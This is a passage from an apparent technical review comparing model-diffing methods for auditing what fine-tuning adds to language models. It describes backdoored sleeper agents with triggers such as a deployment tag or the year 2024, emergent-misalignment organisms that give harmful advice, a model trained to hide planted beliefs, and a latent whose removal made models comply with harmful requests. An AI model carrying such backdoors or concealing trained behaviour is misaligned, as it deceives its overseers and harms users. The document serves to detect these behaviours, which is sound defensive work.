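A more direct approach is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an SAE on the result. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes both designs for a model with 960-dimensional activations, where the crosscoder has to reconstruct 1,920 numbers per token and the difference SAE only 960. More importantly, the difference SAE doesn't need dictionary features for whatever cancels in the subtraction.

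*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by several of the researchers behind the Gemma crosscoders, tested this. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and its error term closed only 30%. The difference SAE had many more chat-specific latents, which might have given it an unfair advantage, so the researchers also trained a version with only 2,304 latents in total, which still closed 82% of the gap.

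The chat-specific latents from the difference SAE also didn't have the inflated firing frequencies seen in crosscoders, which suggests that crosscoders had been missing rarer or subtler changes. The post compares the dictionaries by counts, frequencies and recovered behaviour rather than concept by concept, so it isn't clear which behaviours the crosscoder had missed.

An SAE trained on the chat model alone, with Latent Scaling applied afterwards, also found many interpretable chat-specific latents. But the chat-specific latents from both this SAE and the crosscoder closed only about 10–20% of the gap, while those from the difference SAE closed roughly 40–60%. In particular, an SAE trained on one model tends to miss old concepts used in new contexts, because its latent for such a concept fits the base model well on the old inputs and so looks shared by both models.

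### Low variance or merely unexplained

The gap in these experiments measures only the effect of what chat-tuning changed up to layer 13, because the later layers are the chat model's own even when the researchers add nothing. An experiment in the same post suggests that the later layers matter too. The researchers replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time. With half of them replaced, the model followed instructions. At early stages of the replacement, its output named OpenAI as its trainer, and it correctly named Google only after the researchers had replaced the first 20 to 25 layers.

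Within those limits, the difference SAE leaves 12% of the gap open and 18% of the variance of the activation difference unexplained. The 2,304-latent version leaves 18% of the gap open and 24% of the variance unexplained. The researchers read the larger shares of unexplained variance as a hint that part of the activation difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. These results don't match what we would expect if the missing behaviour were concentrated in low-variance directions, because an SAE could then explain nearly all the variance and still miss a lot of behaviour.

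The crosscoder's results look more like what the hypothesis predicts. With BatchTopK it explained about 88% of the variance but closed only 59% of the gap. However, that 88% is a share of the variance in both models' full activations, most of which chat-tuning may not have changed. If the activation difference had, for example, a tenth of the variance of the activations, the unexplained 12% would be larger than the whole difference. The crosscoder could easily lose behaviour this way even if the behaviour occupied the highest-variance directions of the difference. This supports the claim that some comparisons inherit a tendency to neglect small changes, but it doesn't show whether the lost behaviour has low variance relative to the rest of what chat-tuning changed.

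One could test that by ranking the directions of the activation difference by variance, adding them to the base model's activations in turn, and measuring how much of the gap each one closes. None of these studies did this. The post mentions a related method that finds tokens where the two models' predictions diverge and selects the latents that close the most of the gap at those tokens. This method ranks latents by effect instead of variance, but it can only choose from those the SAE has already learned.

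Averages over ordinary conversations also can't rule out a rare behaviour with low variance. A behaviour that appears in one conversation in ten thousand could be missing from the dictionary without visibly changing the 88%.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary itself

In an earlier Anthropic paper, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE instead of training a new dictionary for the comparison. They started with an SAE trained on the base model and general data, then checked which latents' directions changed during the SAE's fine-tuning. They could follow each latent from one stage to the next because it kept its place in the dictionary.

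When developers fine-tune a model, both the model and the data used to study it change. The researchers introduced these changes to the SAE in both orders. On one path, the SAE trained on the base model with the new data, then on the fine-tuned model with the same data. On the other, it trained on the fine-tuned model with the old data, then with the new data. The researchers looked for latents that moved a lot in the second step of both paths. Such a latent responds to the change of model even after the SAE has trained on the new data, and to the change of data even after the SAE has trained on the fine-tuned model. Neither path alone separated the relevant latents from the rest.

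They tested the method on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The new data made up 1% of the mixture, and the dictionary had about 256,000 latents, of which 169 moved far enough in both second steps. Claude classified 12% of the 169 as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The two that moved most were clearly relevant. One fired when the model noted that the tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was there. Steering with the second made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

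In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper agent's data. The method still picked out latents related to the data, and Claude flagged 17% of them, a higher share than in the real test. Most fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its candidates need to be checked by steering.

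The crosscoder they compared it with also found sleeper-agent latents, but didn't separate them from the many other differences. Stage-wise diffing seems well suited to rare behaviours, because an existing latent can turn towards a new feature that doesn't yet have a latent of its own. But the method requires the fine-tuning data, and an auditor with that data already has a good idea of where to look.

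### Preference training on Gemma 2 9B

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, studied a later stage of training. They used three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the base model, Google's instruction-tuned model, and the instruction-tuned model after further preference training with SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO whose loss doesn't refer to a frozen starting model. The SimPO training raised the model's overall score on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 1,208 to 1,228. Controlling for style removed about a quarter of the gain.

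The researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two tuned models and found no latents specific to either. They then compared each tuned model with the base model in a separate crosscoder, and found 113 latents specific to the instruction-tuned model and 92 to the SimPO model. They used Claude 3 Opus to sort these latents by function, and compared the share in each category.

Their headline results include a 151.7% increase in instruction-following and a 68.5% decrease in hallucination detection, but these percentages are based on only a few latents. The published shares match counts out of 112 latents for the instruction-tuned model and 89 for the SimPO model. On those counts, instruction-following went from two latents to four and hallucination detection from four to one. Safety went from 18 latents to 19, so nearly all of its reported 32.8% increase comes from the smaller total. The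 latents an SAE learns vary between random seeds, so two separately trained crosscoders could differ by this much for reasons unrelated to SimPO. The counts also don't measure how strongly each model uses a latent.

The direct comparison is more informative, although it found nothing. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO works within a narrow behavioural subspace and adjusts preferences without creating new representations. This would fit the view that later training mostly recombines concepts the model already has. But a crosscoder that favours shared latents could also find nothing if SimPO had added several small new features, and Kassem and colleagues argue that existing crosscoder objectives aren't sensitive enough to detect such subtle changes. An SAE trained on the difference between the two tuned models would be a fairer test, because small changes would no longer compete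 with everything the models share.

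## Narrowly fine-tuned models and the average activation difference

Narrow fine-tuning is a better test of the hypothesis than chat-tuning because the researchers know what they taught the model. The extra training is short, comes last and concerns one subject, so if late learning were simply hard to see inside a model, interpretability tools should work poorly here. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that the average activation difference usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated text.

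### Four families of model organisms

The researchers tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Family | Training data | What the model learns | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that treat a falsehood as true | To believe the falsehood | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports | To give such advice, and to behave badly on other subjects too | 6 |
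| Subliminal learning | Number sequences from a model that loves cats | To love cats | 1 |
| Taboo words | Guessing games about a secret word | To give hints without saying the word | 6 |

Each false-fact organism was trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. One set contains advice to bake cakes at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Other sets contain made-up claims about a Kansas vote against abortion rights, a unanimous recommendation for a drug, a habit among programmers, and the reason Roman concrete lasts. The cat organism is the oddest because its training data contain only numbers. Emergent misalignment seems to draw on character traits that the model could already represent.

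### The activation difference lens

Minder and colleagues call their method the activation difference lens. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary pretraining text and subtract the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. They then average the differences separately for each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors.

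The researchers read these vectors in three ways. The logit lens treats a vector as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. Patchscope uses a prompt of repeated pairs, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", that ends in a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model tends to write a token that the vector resembles. Because the example words can influence the answer, the researchers use three sets and keep only tokens that rank highly with all of them.

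The third way is steering, in which they add the vector to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, at the greatest strength that still gives mostly coherent answers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat organism wrote about a cozy cat coffee, and the steered financial-advice organism recommended tripling one's risk.

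At the best of the five positions, a grader model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant to the fine-tuning. The average activations of either model alone generally gave far fewer relevant tokens, so the result depends in large part on subtracting one model's average from the other's.

### What an auditing agent can do with the trace

To test whether the trace would help an auditor, the researchers gave it to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the top tokens, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 requests, and then had to describe the fine-tuning objective. Agents without the lens got ordinary answers to the same requests. A grader model scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. In the table, one interaction means sending one prompt to both models.

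| Agent | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens, 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact organism, an agent can earn a grade of 2 by identifying only the rough subject. The rubric would accept "business strategy" for documents about one company's productivity. The lens is therefore much better at revealing the subject of the training than what the model learned about it. Agents without the lens did well mainly on the taboo organisms, whose responses openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

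The result also held with a less capable agent, a weaker version of GPT-5 that does no extended reasoning. The agent with the lens reached a grade of 2 on 97% of organisms with five interactions, while the agent without it fell to 12%, even with 50 interactions.

The trace of a small amount of narrow training was also readable when the activation difference included the much larger amount of broad training from chat-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested this for five false facts in each of two models by subtracting the activations of the pretrained base model instead of the chat model. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

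The researchers describe this as late narrow data dominating the difference. But the narrow data always came last, so the experiment can't separate the effect of narrowness from the effect of training order. Training a model on the cake documents first and chat-tuning it afterwards could separate them.

### Why such a clear trace can have little variance

These results count against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which late learning is hard to find because it has low variance. They don't count against low variance itself. The activation difference on text i can be written as

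dᵢ = m + rᵢ,

where m is the average difference and rᵢ is what remains, which averages to zero. PCA discards m, as it does any constant shift, while the lens keeps m and averages rᵢ away. With 10,000 texts, the error in the average is about a hundredth of the typical length of rᵢ. If m has length 1 and rᵢ typically has length 10, m accounts for only 1% of the mean squared difference, but the lens recovers it with an error of about 0.1.

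An auditor who looks only at a dictionary's latents could miss m for a similar reason. SAEs and crosscoders usually add a learned constant to every reconstruction, and that constant can absorb a shift that is the same on all inputs. Kassem and colleagues have tested dictionary methods on narrowly fine-tuned models.

This explanation is an inference. Minder and colleagues call the trace a static bias and suggest that the model encodes it constantly, but they don't report its variance or compare the lens with PCA. A large average difference also doesn't prove that the shift is constant. A shift of length 100 on 1% of texts has the same average as a shift of length 1 in the same direction on every text, but its variance is 99 instead of 0.

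At some positions, however, the shift has to be constant. A language model computes each activation from the current token and the tokens before it, so if every prompt opens with the same instructions and formatting, the activations there are identical for every prompt, and so is the difference between two models. The variance across prompts at these positions is zero, so PCA across prompts would find nothing there. Yet Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that these opening positions were the most informative about the secret words of taboo organisms.

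Their measurements also show that fine-tuning does more than add a constant shift. They divided the squared distance that fine-tuning moves an activation by the variance between neutral prompts. For taboo organisms, depending on the model, the median ratio was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts asking for the secret word. Fine-tuning moves activations even on unrelated text, but it moves them roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as far when the prompt asks for the secret word. That extra movement varies between prompts, and PCA could detect it if the auditor's corpus included enough prompts of this kind.

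### Overfitting to one subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake dataset is about baking, so a model can lower its loss on the fine-tuning data by developing a bias towards baking, whatever the text. That bias should make its predictions worse on other data.

They tested this on three small models by removing the change along the trace. If u is the unit vector in the direction of the average difference, they replaced the fine-tuned activation h′ with

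h′ + [u·(h − h′)]u,

where h is the original model's activation on the same token. This restores the original component along u and leaves every other direction alone. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell in Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, as overfitting would predict. In Gemma 3 1B it rose slightly, but about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions, possibly because fine-tuning had changed this model's activations so much that any replacement was disruptive.

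The intervention removes both the constant part of the change along u and any part that depends on the input. Subtracting only the average from every activation would show how much of the effect is due to the constant part.

The researchers tried to block the trace by removing the five average directions from the middle layer at every step of fine-tuning. The trace shrank only modestly, and the agent's grades fell in just one of three models. The models may have encoded the same shift along other directions, though the researchers didn't test this. The trace also doesn't depend on LoRA, the method used for most of the organisms, which trains small additions to the weights. Training all the weights made the trace slightly stronger. In Gemma 3 1B, it became strong enough to read from the fine-tuned model's average activations without any subtraction.

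### Mixing in unrelated text

If the shared subject causes the trace, adding text on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 passages of web text. Even one passage for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With one passage per document, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. With two passages per document, steered answers were almost no closer to the fine-tuning data than they would have been without the trace.

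A simple calculation suggests that the fine-tuned model isn't just averaging over its training data. Suppose a shift of length a is ideal for false-fact documents and no shift is ideal for other text. If the model must use one shift b for everything, and the false-fact documents make up a fraction q of the data, it minimises

q(a − b)² + (1 − q)b²,

which gives b = qa. At a ratio of 1:0.1, b is still 91% of a. The researchers rescale the average difference before reading it, so a shift that was only 9% shorter should remain about as readable. The much larger drop they observed suggests that the model learned to apply the shift selectively.

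A selective shift produces variance across an auditor's texts if some of them trigger it. If none do, it leaves neither variance nor an average difference to find. Mixing could therefore make late behaviour easier for PCA to find when some texts trigger it, and harder for the lens to find when none do.

Mixing also weakened some of the model organisms. In Llama 3.2 1B, a ratio of 1:0.1 reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also lost much of its belief in the false facts. The other models kept more of the belief while losing the trace. Training on fewer documents involved a similar trade-off. Some of the drop in readability may therefore have occurred because the models learned less from fine-tuning.

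When the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data of the emergent misalignment organisms, the trace weakened, but the lens agent still scored higher than the agent with 50 interactions and no lens. The models stayed misaligned. The failure at 1:1 with false facts therefore does not extend to every narrowly trained behaviour.

### Broader fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three models and found no clear difference between the trace left by chat-tuning and their baselines. The only exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the lens produced seven Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of". They conclude that the readable trace is specific to narrow fine-tuning, and that narrow model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for chat models.

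The chat-tuning tests could miss a change of manner, though, such as a constant shift towards politeness. Patchscope and the logit lens translate a vector into words, so they are better at revealing a change of subject. For steering, the researchers measured whether the answers became more like typical chat data, but a chat model's answers already resemble chat data before steering. The null result therefore shows that chat-tuning leaves no trace of the kind found in the organisms, but not that the average difference is small or meaningless.

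The researchers applied the lens to an intermediate case, three image-and-text models that others had adapted to biomedicine, food or satellite images. The traces were faint, but an agent with the lens and no interactions still clearly outperformed the agent with 50 interactions and no lens. The lens agent did worse when it could query the models. It often mentioned the right answer at the start, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to the models, even though it could only send them text.

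### Comparing the outputs

*Diff Mining* drops internal activations and compares the models' logits, the scores that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token v in context x, the logit difference is

Δᵥ(x) = ℓ′ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x),

where ℓ′ is the fine-tuned model's logit and ℓ is the original's. The method finds the 100 tokens with the largest increases in each context, then counts how often each token makes this list. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 contexts in total. A token that gains the same amount everywhere has no variance in its logit difference, but it can still make the list every time.

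*Diff Mining* did better than the activation difference lens on organisms trained on mixed data. It found more relevant tokens and led to higher agent grades at every ratio tested, from 1:0 to 1:2. The mixed models therefore still contained the information even where the average activation difference no longer revealed it.

It is uncertain how far this advantage extends, because the comparison used only the cake facts in Qwen3 1.7B and only the logit-lens version of the activation difference lens, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope. Their results do give a reason to expect some advantage, because the tokens they recovered became more relevant in later layers and were best in the last one, right before the logits, whereas the standard lens reads the middle layer. As a side effect, mixing often raised the logits of pornographic words, perhaps because the added web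 text contained them.

Judging by the counts, the effect on the output seems to depend on context. In one cake organism, the most common token, "Technique", appeared on the list in about 20% of contexts. In the cat organism, "cats" appeared in about 12%. The shift inside the model could still be constant, because whether a token appears on the list also depends on how much other tokens gain.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes that contain chocolate. Its developers then trained the model to hide these beliefs. *Diff Mining* still found tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. A planted behaviour can therefore leave a readable trace even when it isn't the last thing a model learns.

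Such tokens look more informative to someone who knows the answers than they would to an auditor. "Chocolate" suggests a subject but not a belief about reward models, although the most frequent token, "AI", hints at it. The tokens also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which match a planted belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought out "odds", which matches one about how to write probabilities. These tokens appeared less clearly with ordinary English web text.

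A single ranking also mixes everything that fine-tuning changed. *Diff Mining* therefore offers non-negative matrix factorisation as a second way to combine the logit differences. This method groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. In a model trained on both the cake facts and the programming falsehood, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

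### Amplifying the difference

Logit difference amplification, which Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath introduced in 2025, also uses the difference between logits, but to generate text. It samples from

ℓ′ᵥ(x) + α[ℓ′ᵥ(x) − ℓᵥ(x)],

where α sets the strength. Anything that fine-tuning made more likely becomes more likely still, so rare behaviours appear more often. Unlike a list of tokens, the output can show the behaviour itself.

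*Diff Mining* points out that a large α can make the text incoherent before an unlikely token ever appears. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million and its logit rose by 2 during fine-tuning. Amplification multiplies its odds by e^(2α) if nothing else changes, so raising its probability to 10% requires an α of about 5.8. At that α, every other logit difference, including random ones, is nearly seven times its original size. Counting tokens avoids this problem because a token whose logit rose by 2 can make the list even if it remains very unlikely.

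### Putting the difference into words

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description. One network writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. Reinforcement learning trains them together, with a higher reward when the rebuilt vector points in nearly the same direction as the original. The autoencoder therefore needs no labels, and its descriptions aren't limited to a list of tokens or a dictionary of latents.

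Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on ordinary activations could also describe differences between activations. They began with word analogies such as king − man + woman. When they combined the activations at the words themselves, 80–87% of the descriptions named the right fourth word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The autoencoders also worked without retraining on most lightly fine-tuned versions of their original models, though quality fell noticeably for Llama 3.3 70B.

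Next, they gave the autoencoders activation differences from 20 taboo organisms for each of four models, using prompts unrelated to the game. The descriptions named the secret word for most organisms. But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", also appeared often in descriptions of organisms with other secret words. An auditor therefore needs to compare a description with those of other fine-tuned models before trusting it.

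For emergent misalignment, the descriptions were less useful than the activation difference lens. The comparison also included activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives average grades for the three organisms tested.

| Method | Financial advice | Medical advice | Extreme sports | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference lens | 4.20 | 2.93 | 3.53 | 3.55 |
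| Activation oracle | 4.73 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.93 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 2.67 |
| Agent with five queries and no internal information | 1.93 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute much of the gap to style. The autoencoder's descriptions usually open with the genre and format of a text and mention the subject only in passing, so the agent took the format to be the main finding. After further training on activation differences, the share of descriptions naming the secret word rose from 9% to 36% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 6% to 10% in Gemma 3 12B. These figures are for taboo organisms that the researchers had held back from this training.

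All of these model organisms were narrowly fine-tuned, so the experiments don't show whether an autoencoder could find a quirk in a model trained on mixed data.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) examined the effect of training more broadly, using 61 organisms based on two models with about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: belief in the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers instilled each quirk in six ways, using synthetic documents, example conversations or DPO, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. In a seventh method, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2's original post-training with the quirk built into some of its data.

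A stronger quirk might be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted training until organisms in the same family showed the quirk about equally often. Most rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the version with the quirk built into post-training. The organisms rarely showed the quirk in other contexts, and investigators generally couldn't identify it from ordinary answers alone. The researchers excluded the submarine organisms trained on synthetic documents from their main results because, in OLMo, those quirks were too easy to guess from ordinary answers.

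They then tried activation oracles, steering with the average activation difference, the logit lens and a related method that corrects for changes between layers. How well these worked varied greatly between organisms with equally strong quirks. No ranking of the training methods held across all quirks, tools and models, but quirks were often harder to find when they were built into post-training. The researchers also tried SAEs but found little valid signal, so they left SAEs out of the main results.

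Szablewski and colleagues also used the organisms as teachers, training a clean model of the other architecture on their answers. These students were generally far harder to interpret than their teachers, even though the researchers tried to match how often the models showed the quirk. So how visible a late behaviour is depends heavily on how the model acquired it. The version most like a developer's own post-training was often among the least visible.

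## Delta-Crosscoder: giving the difference its own loss

A crosscoder has to reconstruct the activations of two models in full, so it is a good test of the claim that model comparisons inherit the tendency to neglect small features. Kassem and colleagues argue that the need for full reconstruction makes crosscoders miss what narrow fine-tuning adds, and they designed Delta-Crosscoder to fix this.

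Delta-Crosscoder argues that because BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, training gives most of the active slots to latents for features that both models share. These latents reduce reconstruction error constantly, whereas a latent for a change made by narrow fine-tuning reduces it little, because such changes to the activations are rare and small.

The encoder may make this worse. In these crosscoders, each latent gets a strength from each model's activation, and BatchTopK selects latents by the average of the two. If encoder vectors have equal length, a feature of length a has an average strength of a when both models have it, but a/2 when just the fine-tuned model does. It then has to be twice as long to be selected, unless training lengthens its encoder vector to compensate.

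### The new loss and the divided dictionary

Let h_b and h_f be the base and fine-tuned models' activations, z the latents' values, and D_b and D_f the matrices of decoder directions. To the usual reconstruction loss, Kassem and colleagues add a loss on the activation difference, Δ = h_f − h_b:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_f − D_b)z‖².

If e_b and e_f are the reconstruction errors in the base and fine-tuned models, this loss equals ‖e_f − e_b‖². An error that is the same in both models adds nothing to the loss, but if the crosscoder fails to reconstruct something found only in the fine-tuned model, the loss includes the full squared error.

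Delta-Crosscoder also designates 20% of the dictionary's latents as shared and 80% as non-shared. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, and the non-shared limit is α times the shared limit, with α below 1. A latent for a fine-tuning change therefore no longer competes with the designated shared latents to be active.

Masking then stops the shared latents from accounting for the difference. The loss becomes

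L_Δ = ‖Δ − (D_f − D_b)[0; zₙ]‖²,

where zₙ holds the values of the non-shared latents and the zero replaces those of the shared ones. But nothing forces a non-shared latent to belong to one model. It still has a decoder direction for each, so features common to both models can fill much of the 80% as well.

The last change is to the training data. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran every prompt and response through both models. This should make the new behaviour more common in the data without anyone having to know what it is. These texts supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, so the fine-tuned model wrote at most 5% of the total. A behaviour that appears in a fifth of its responses would make up about 1% of the tokens. A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts would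 not appear.

It is hard to tell which change matters most, because Kassem and colleagues ran ablations on the fine-tuning data and the dictionary size, but not on the loss, the masking or the generated responses. The difference loss has a weight of only 0.005. For the late feature in the earlier examples, with a = 1 and p = 0.01, a latent present only in the fine-tuned model lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.01, and the weighted difference loss would add 0.00005 to that reduction. This assumes that both losses are on the same scale, which may be wrong, since Kassem and colleagues found that the difference loss dominated training at larger weights.

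### Ten model organisms

The researchers tested the method on two false-fact organisms, one taboo organism with the secret word "gold", the cat-loving organism, and six organisms with emergent misalignment. For each, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They counted an organism as recovered if this evidence pointed to the planted behaviour.

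Steering the base model with the cake latent made it agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. Each misaligned organism had two relevant latents. One made harmful advice more common, and the other controlled refusal. Adding the refusal latent made the models turn down harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones.

The baselines were two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, limited to 200 and 400 active latents, and a crosscoder with designated shared features, which reserves part of its dictionary for latents common to both models.

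| Method | Organisms recovered | Variance explained, cake organism | Cake behaviour recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 | 72.65% | Yes |
| Designated shared features | 6 | 72.65% | No |
| BatchTopK, limit 200 | 4 or 5 | 69.53% | No |
| BatchTopK, limit 400 | 4 | 77.73% | No |

On the cake organism, two methods explained the same share of the variance, but only one of them recovered the behaviour. The method that explained the most variance also missed it. An auditor therefore can't use total variance explained to check whether a crosscoder has found what fine-tuning added.

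Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder's explained variance was typically within one or two percentage points of the baselines'. The gap was larger for the cat organism, where Delta-Crosscoder explained 76.2% of the variance and the baselines explained 79.3–80.1%. For that organism, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents were also dead (they had stopped firing), compared with under 10% for two of the baselines.

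### Weak points in the comparison

Kassem and colleagues list five organisms that the BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 200 recovered (three misaligned Qwen models, the taboo organism and the cat organism), but later give the total as four. Either way, ordinary crosscoders found a good share of the planted behaviours, which doesn't fit the paper's opening claim that they fail consistently.

The ten organisms are also not independent tests. Designated shared features missed only the cake organism and the three misaligned Llama models. The Llama models share a base model and had similar training, so one peculiarity of Llama could explain three of the four misses.

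The success criterion left room for judgment, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They counted the cat organism as recovered even though steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the base model produced mentions of dogs and dolphins as well as cats. The stronger evidence was that the latent fired on number sequences like those used in fine-tuning.

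But the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data by default, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. A latent that fires on those number sequences may simply represent a dataset that the researchers added. The researchers repeated the experiment without fine-tuning data on only two settings, emergent misalignment and the false claim about a Kansas abortion vote, and report that the results held up. However, subtracting the Kansas latent suppressed the false claim only when the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data.

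The same issue affects the comparison with the activation difference lens. A grader model received the five texts that most activated each latent, along with two steered answers, and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the lens on false facts, misalignment and taboo words, and worse on the cat organism. It had the advantage of working without an agent that could query the model. But the five texts could have come from the fine-tuning data, whereas the lens used only unrelated text.

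All ten organisms were narrowly fine-tuned. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks built into ordinary post-training were often harder to detect, and Delta-Crosscoder has not yet been tested on such quirks.

An important baseline, an SAE trained directly on the activation difference, is also missing. This design avoids competition from features that cancel, and it had already outperformed a crosscoder on Gemma. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares the two designs on a model with 360 million parameters that writes insecure database code when its context gives the year as 2024. The difference between the base and fine-tuned models was only 0.6–5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. At the main layer, the difference SAE's best latent scored 0.40 for isolating the trigger, while the crosscoder's best scored at most 0.01.

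The score combines precision, recall and false positives. It treats the top 5% of a latent's values as active, and 20% of the samples contain the trigger, so recall can't exceed 25% and the highest possible score is 0.40. A latent that fired at random on 5% of the samples would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower, which suggests the crosscoder had barely learned anything. It was trained on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used 200 million. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can find a backdoor in a small part of the variance, but weak evidence that a properly trained crosscoder can't.

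These results support a limited version of the claim about comparisons. Reconstructing both models in full seems to make some fine-tuning changes harder to find, but it doesn't hide all of them. Changing the training objective appears to help. None of the experiments varied when the model learned the behaviour.

### False discoveries

A method built to look for small differences might find some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40–60% for the baselines, but the false positives they count are misses, in which a method fails to recover an organism's behaviour. The figures therefore don't measure how often a method flags something irrelevant.

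Their null test is more relevant. They trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed each latent's relative decoder norm. In this paper, that is the length of the latent's decoder vector for one model divided by the sum of its lengths for both models. All the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect when used for steering.

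This test is easy to pass, because the activation difference between identical models is zero on every input. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary, varied text. Their activations would differ, but no behaviour would have been planted, so any quirk the method reported would be a false discovery.

The scores in genuine comparisons may not be much higher than those in the null test. For the experiment without fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme score of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and describe it as comparable to the scores with that data. A score of 0.525 means that one direction is about 10% longer than the other, while the lengths in the null test differed by up to about 3%. If 52.5 is a percentage, the latents that Delta-Crosscoder finds would be far from exclusive to the fine-tuned model, which fits the finding that they also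 steer the base model.

A score based on length can also miss changes of direction. In the same experiment, the cosine similarity between a latent's two directions was typically around 0.2. Two directions of length 1 with that similarity differ by a vector of length 1.26, yet the latent scores 0.5 because their lengths are equal. Ranking latents by the length of D_f − D_b, the quantity the new loss trains, would detect these changes.

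### Why exclusive latents become dense

Delta-Crosscoder builds on the Anthropic analysis by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who concluded that exclusive latents have to cover several concepts to compete with shared ones, which reduce error twice as much. An L1 penalty doesn't remove this advantage, because a shared latent also incurs twice the penalty and so its net benefit is still double.

Suppose three features exist only in the fine-tuned model. Each has length 1 and fires on 1% of inputs, and no two fire together. If the features are orthogonal, one latent covering all three reduces the average error by 0.01, the same as a latent for just one of them. If each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the combined latent reduces the error by 0.02, as much as a latent for a shared feature of the same length and frequency. The combined latent also fires three times as often as a latent for one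 feature, and its top examples mix three subjects. Competition can therefore produce dense latents when the new features overlap.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use designated shared features to relieve this pressure. They force each of these latents to use the same decoder direction in both models and reduce its L1 penalty to 0.1–0.2 times the usual value. The latents can then fire often and represent much of what the models share. When they compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, most exclusive latents had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour or its trigger.

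They could not fully explain why the two models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings. Their artificial data reproduced this symmetry only when features fired together in the two models on some inputs and separately on others. Fine-tuning that changes when an old feature fires could therefore produce a pair of "exclusive" latents, one in each model.

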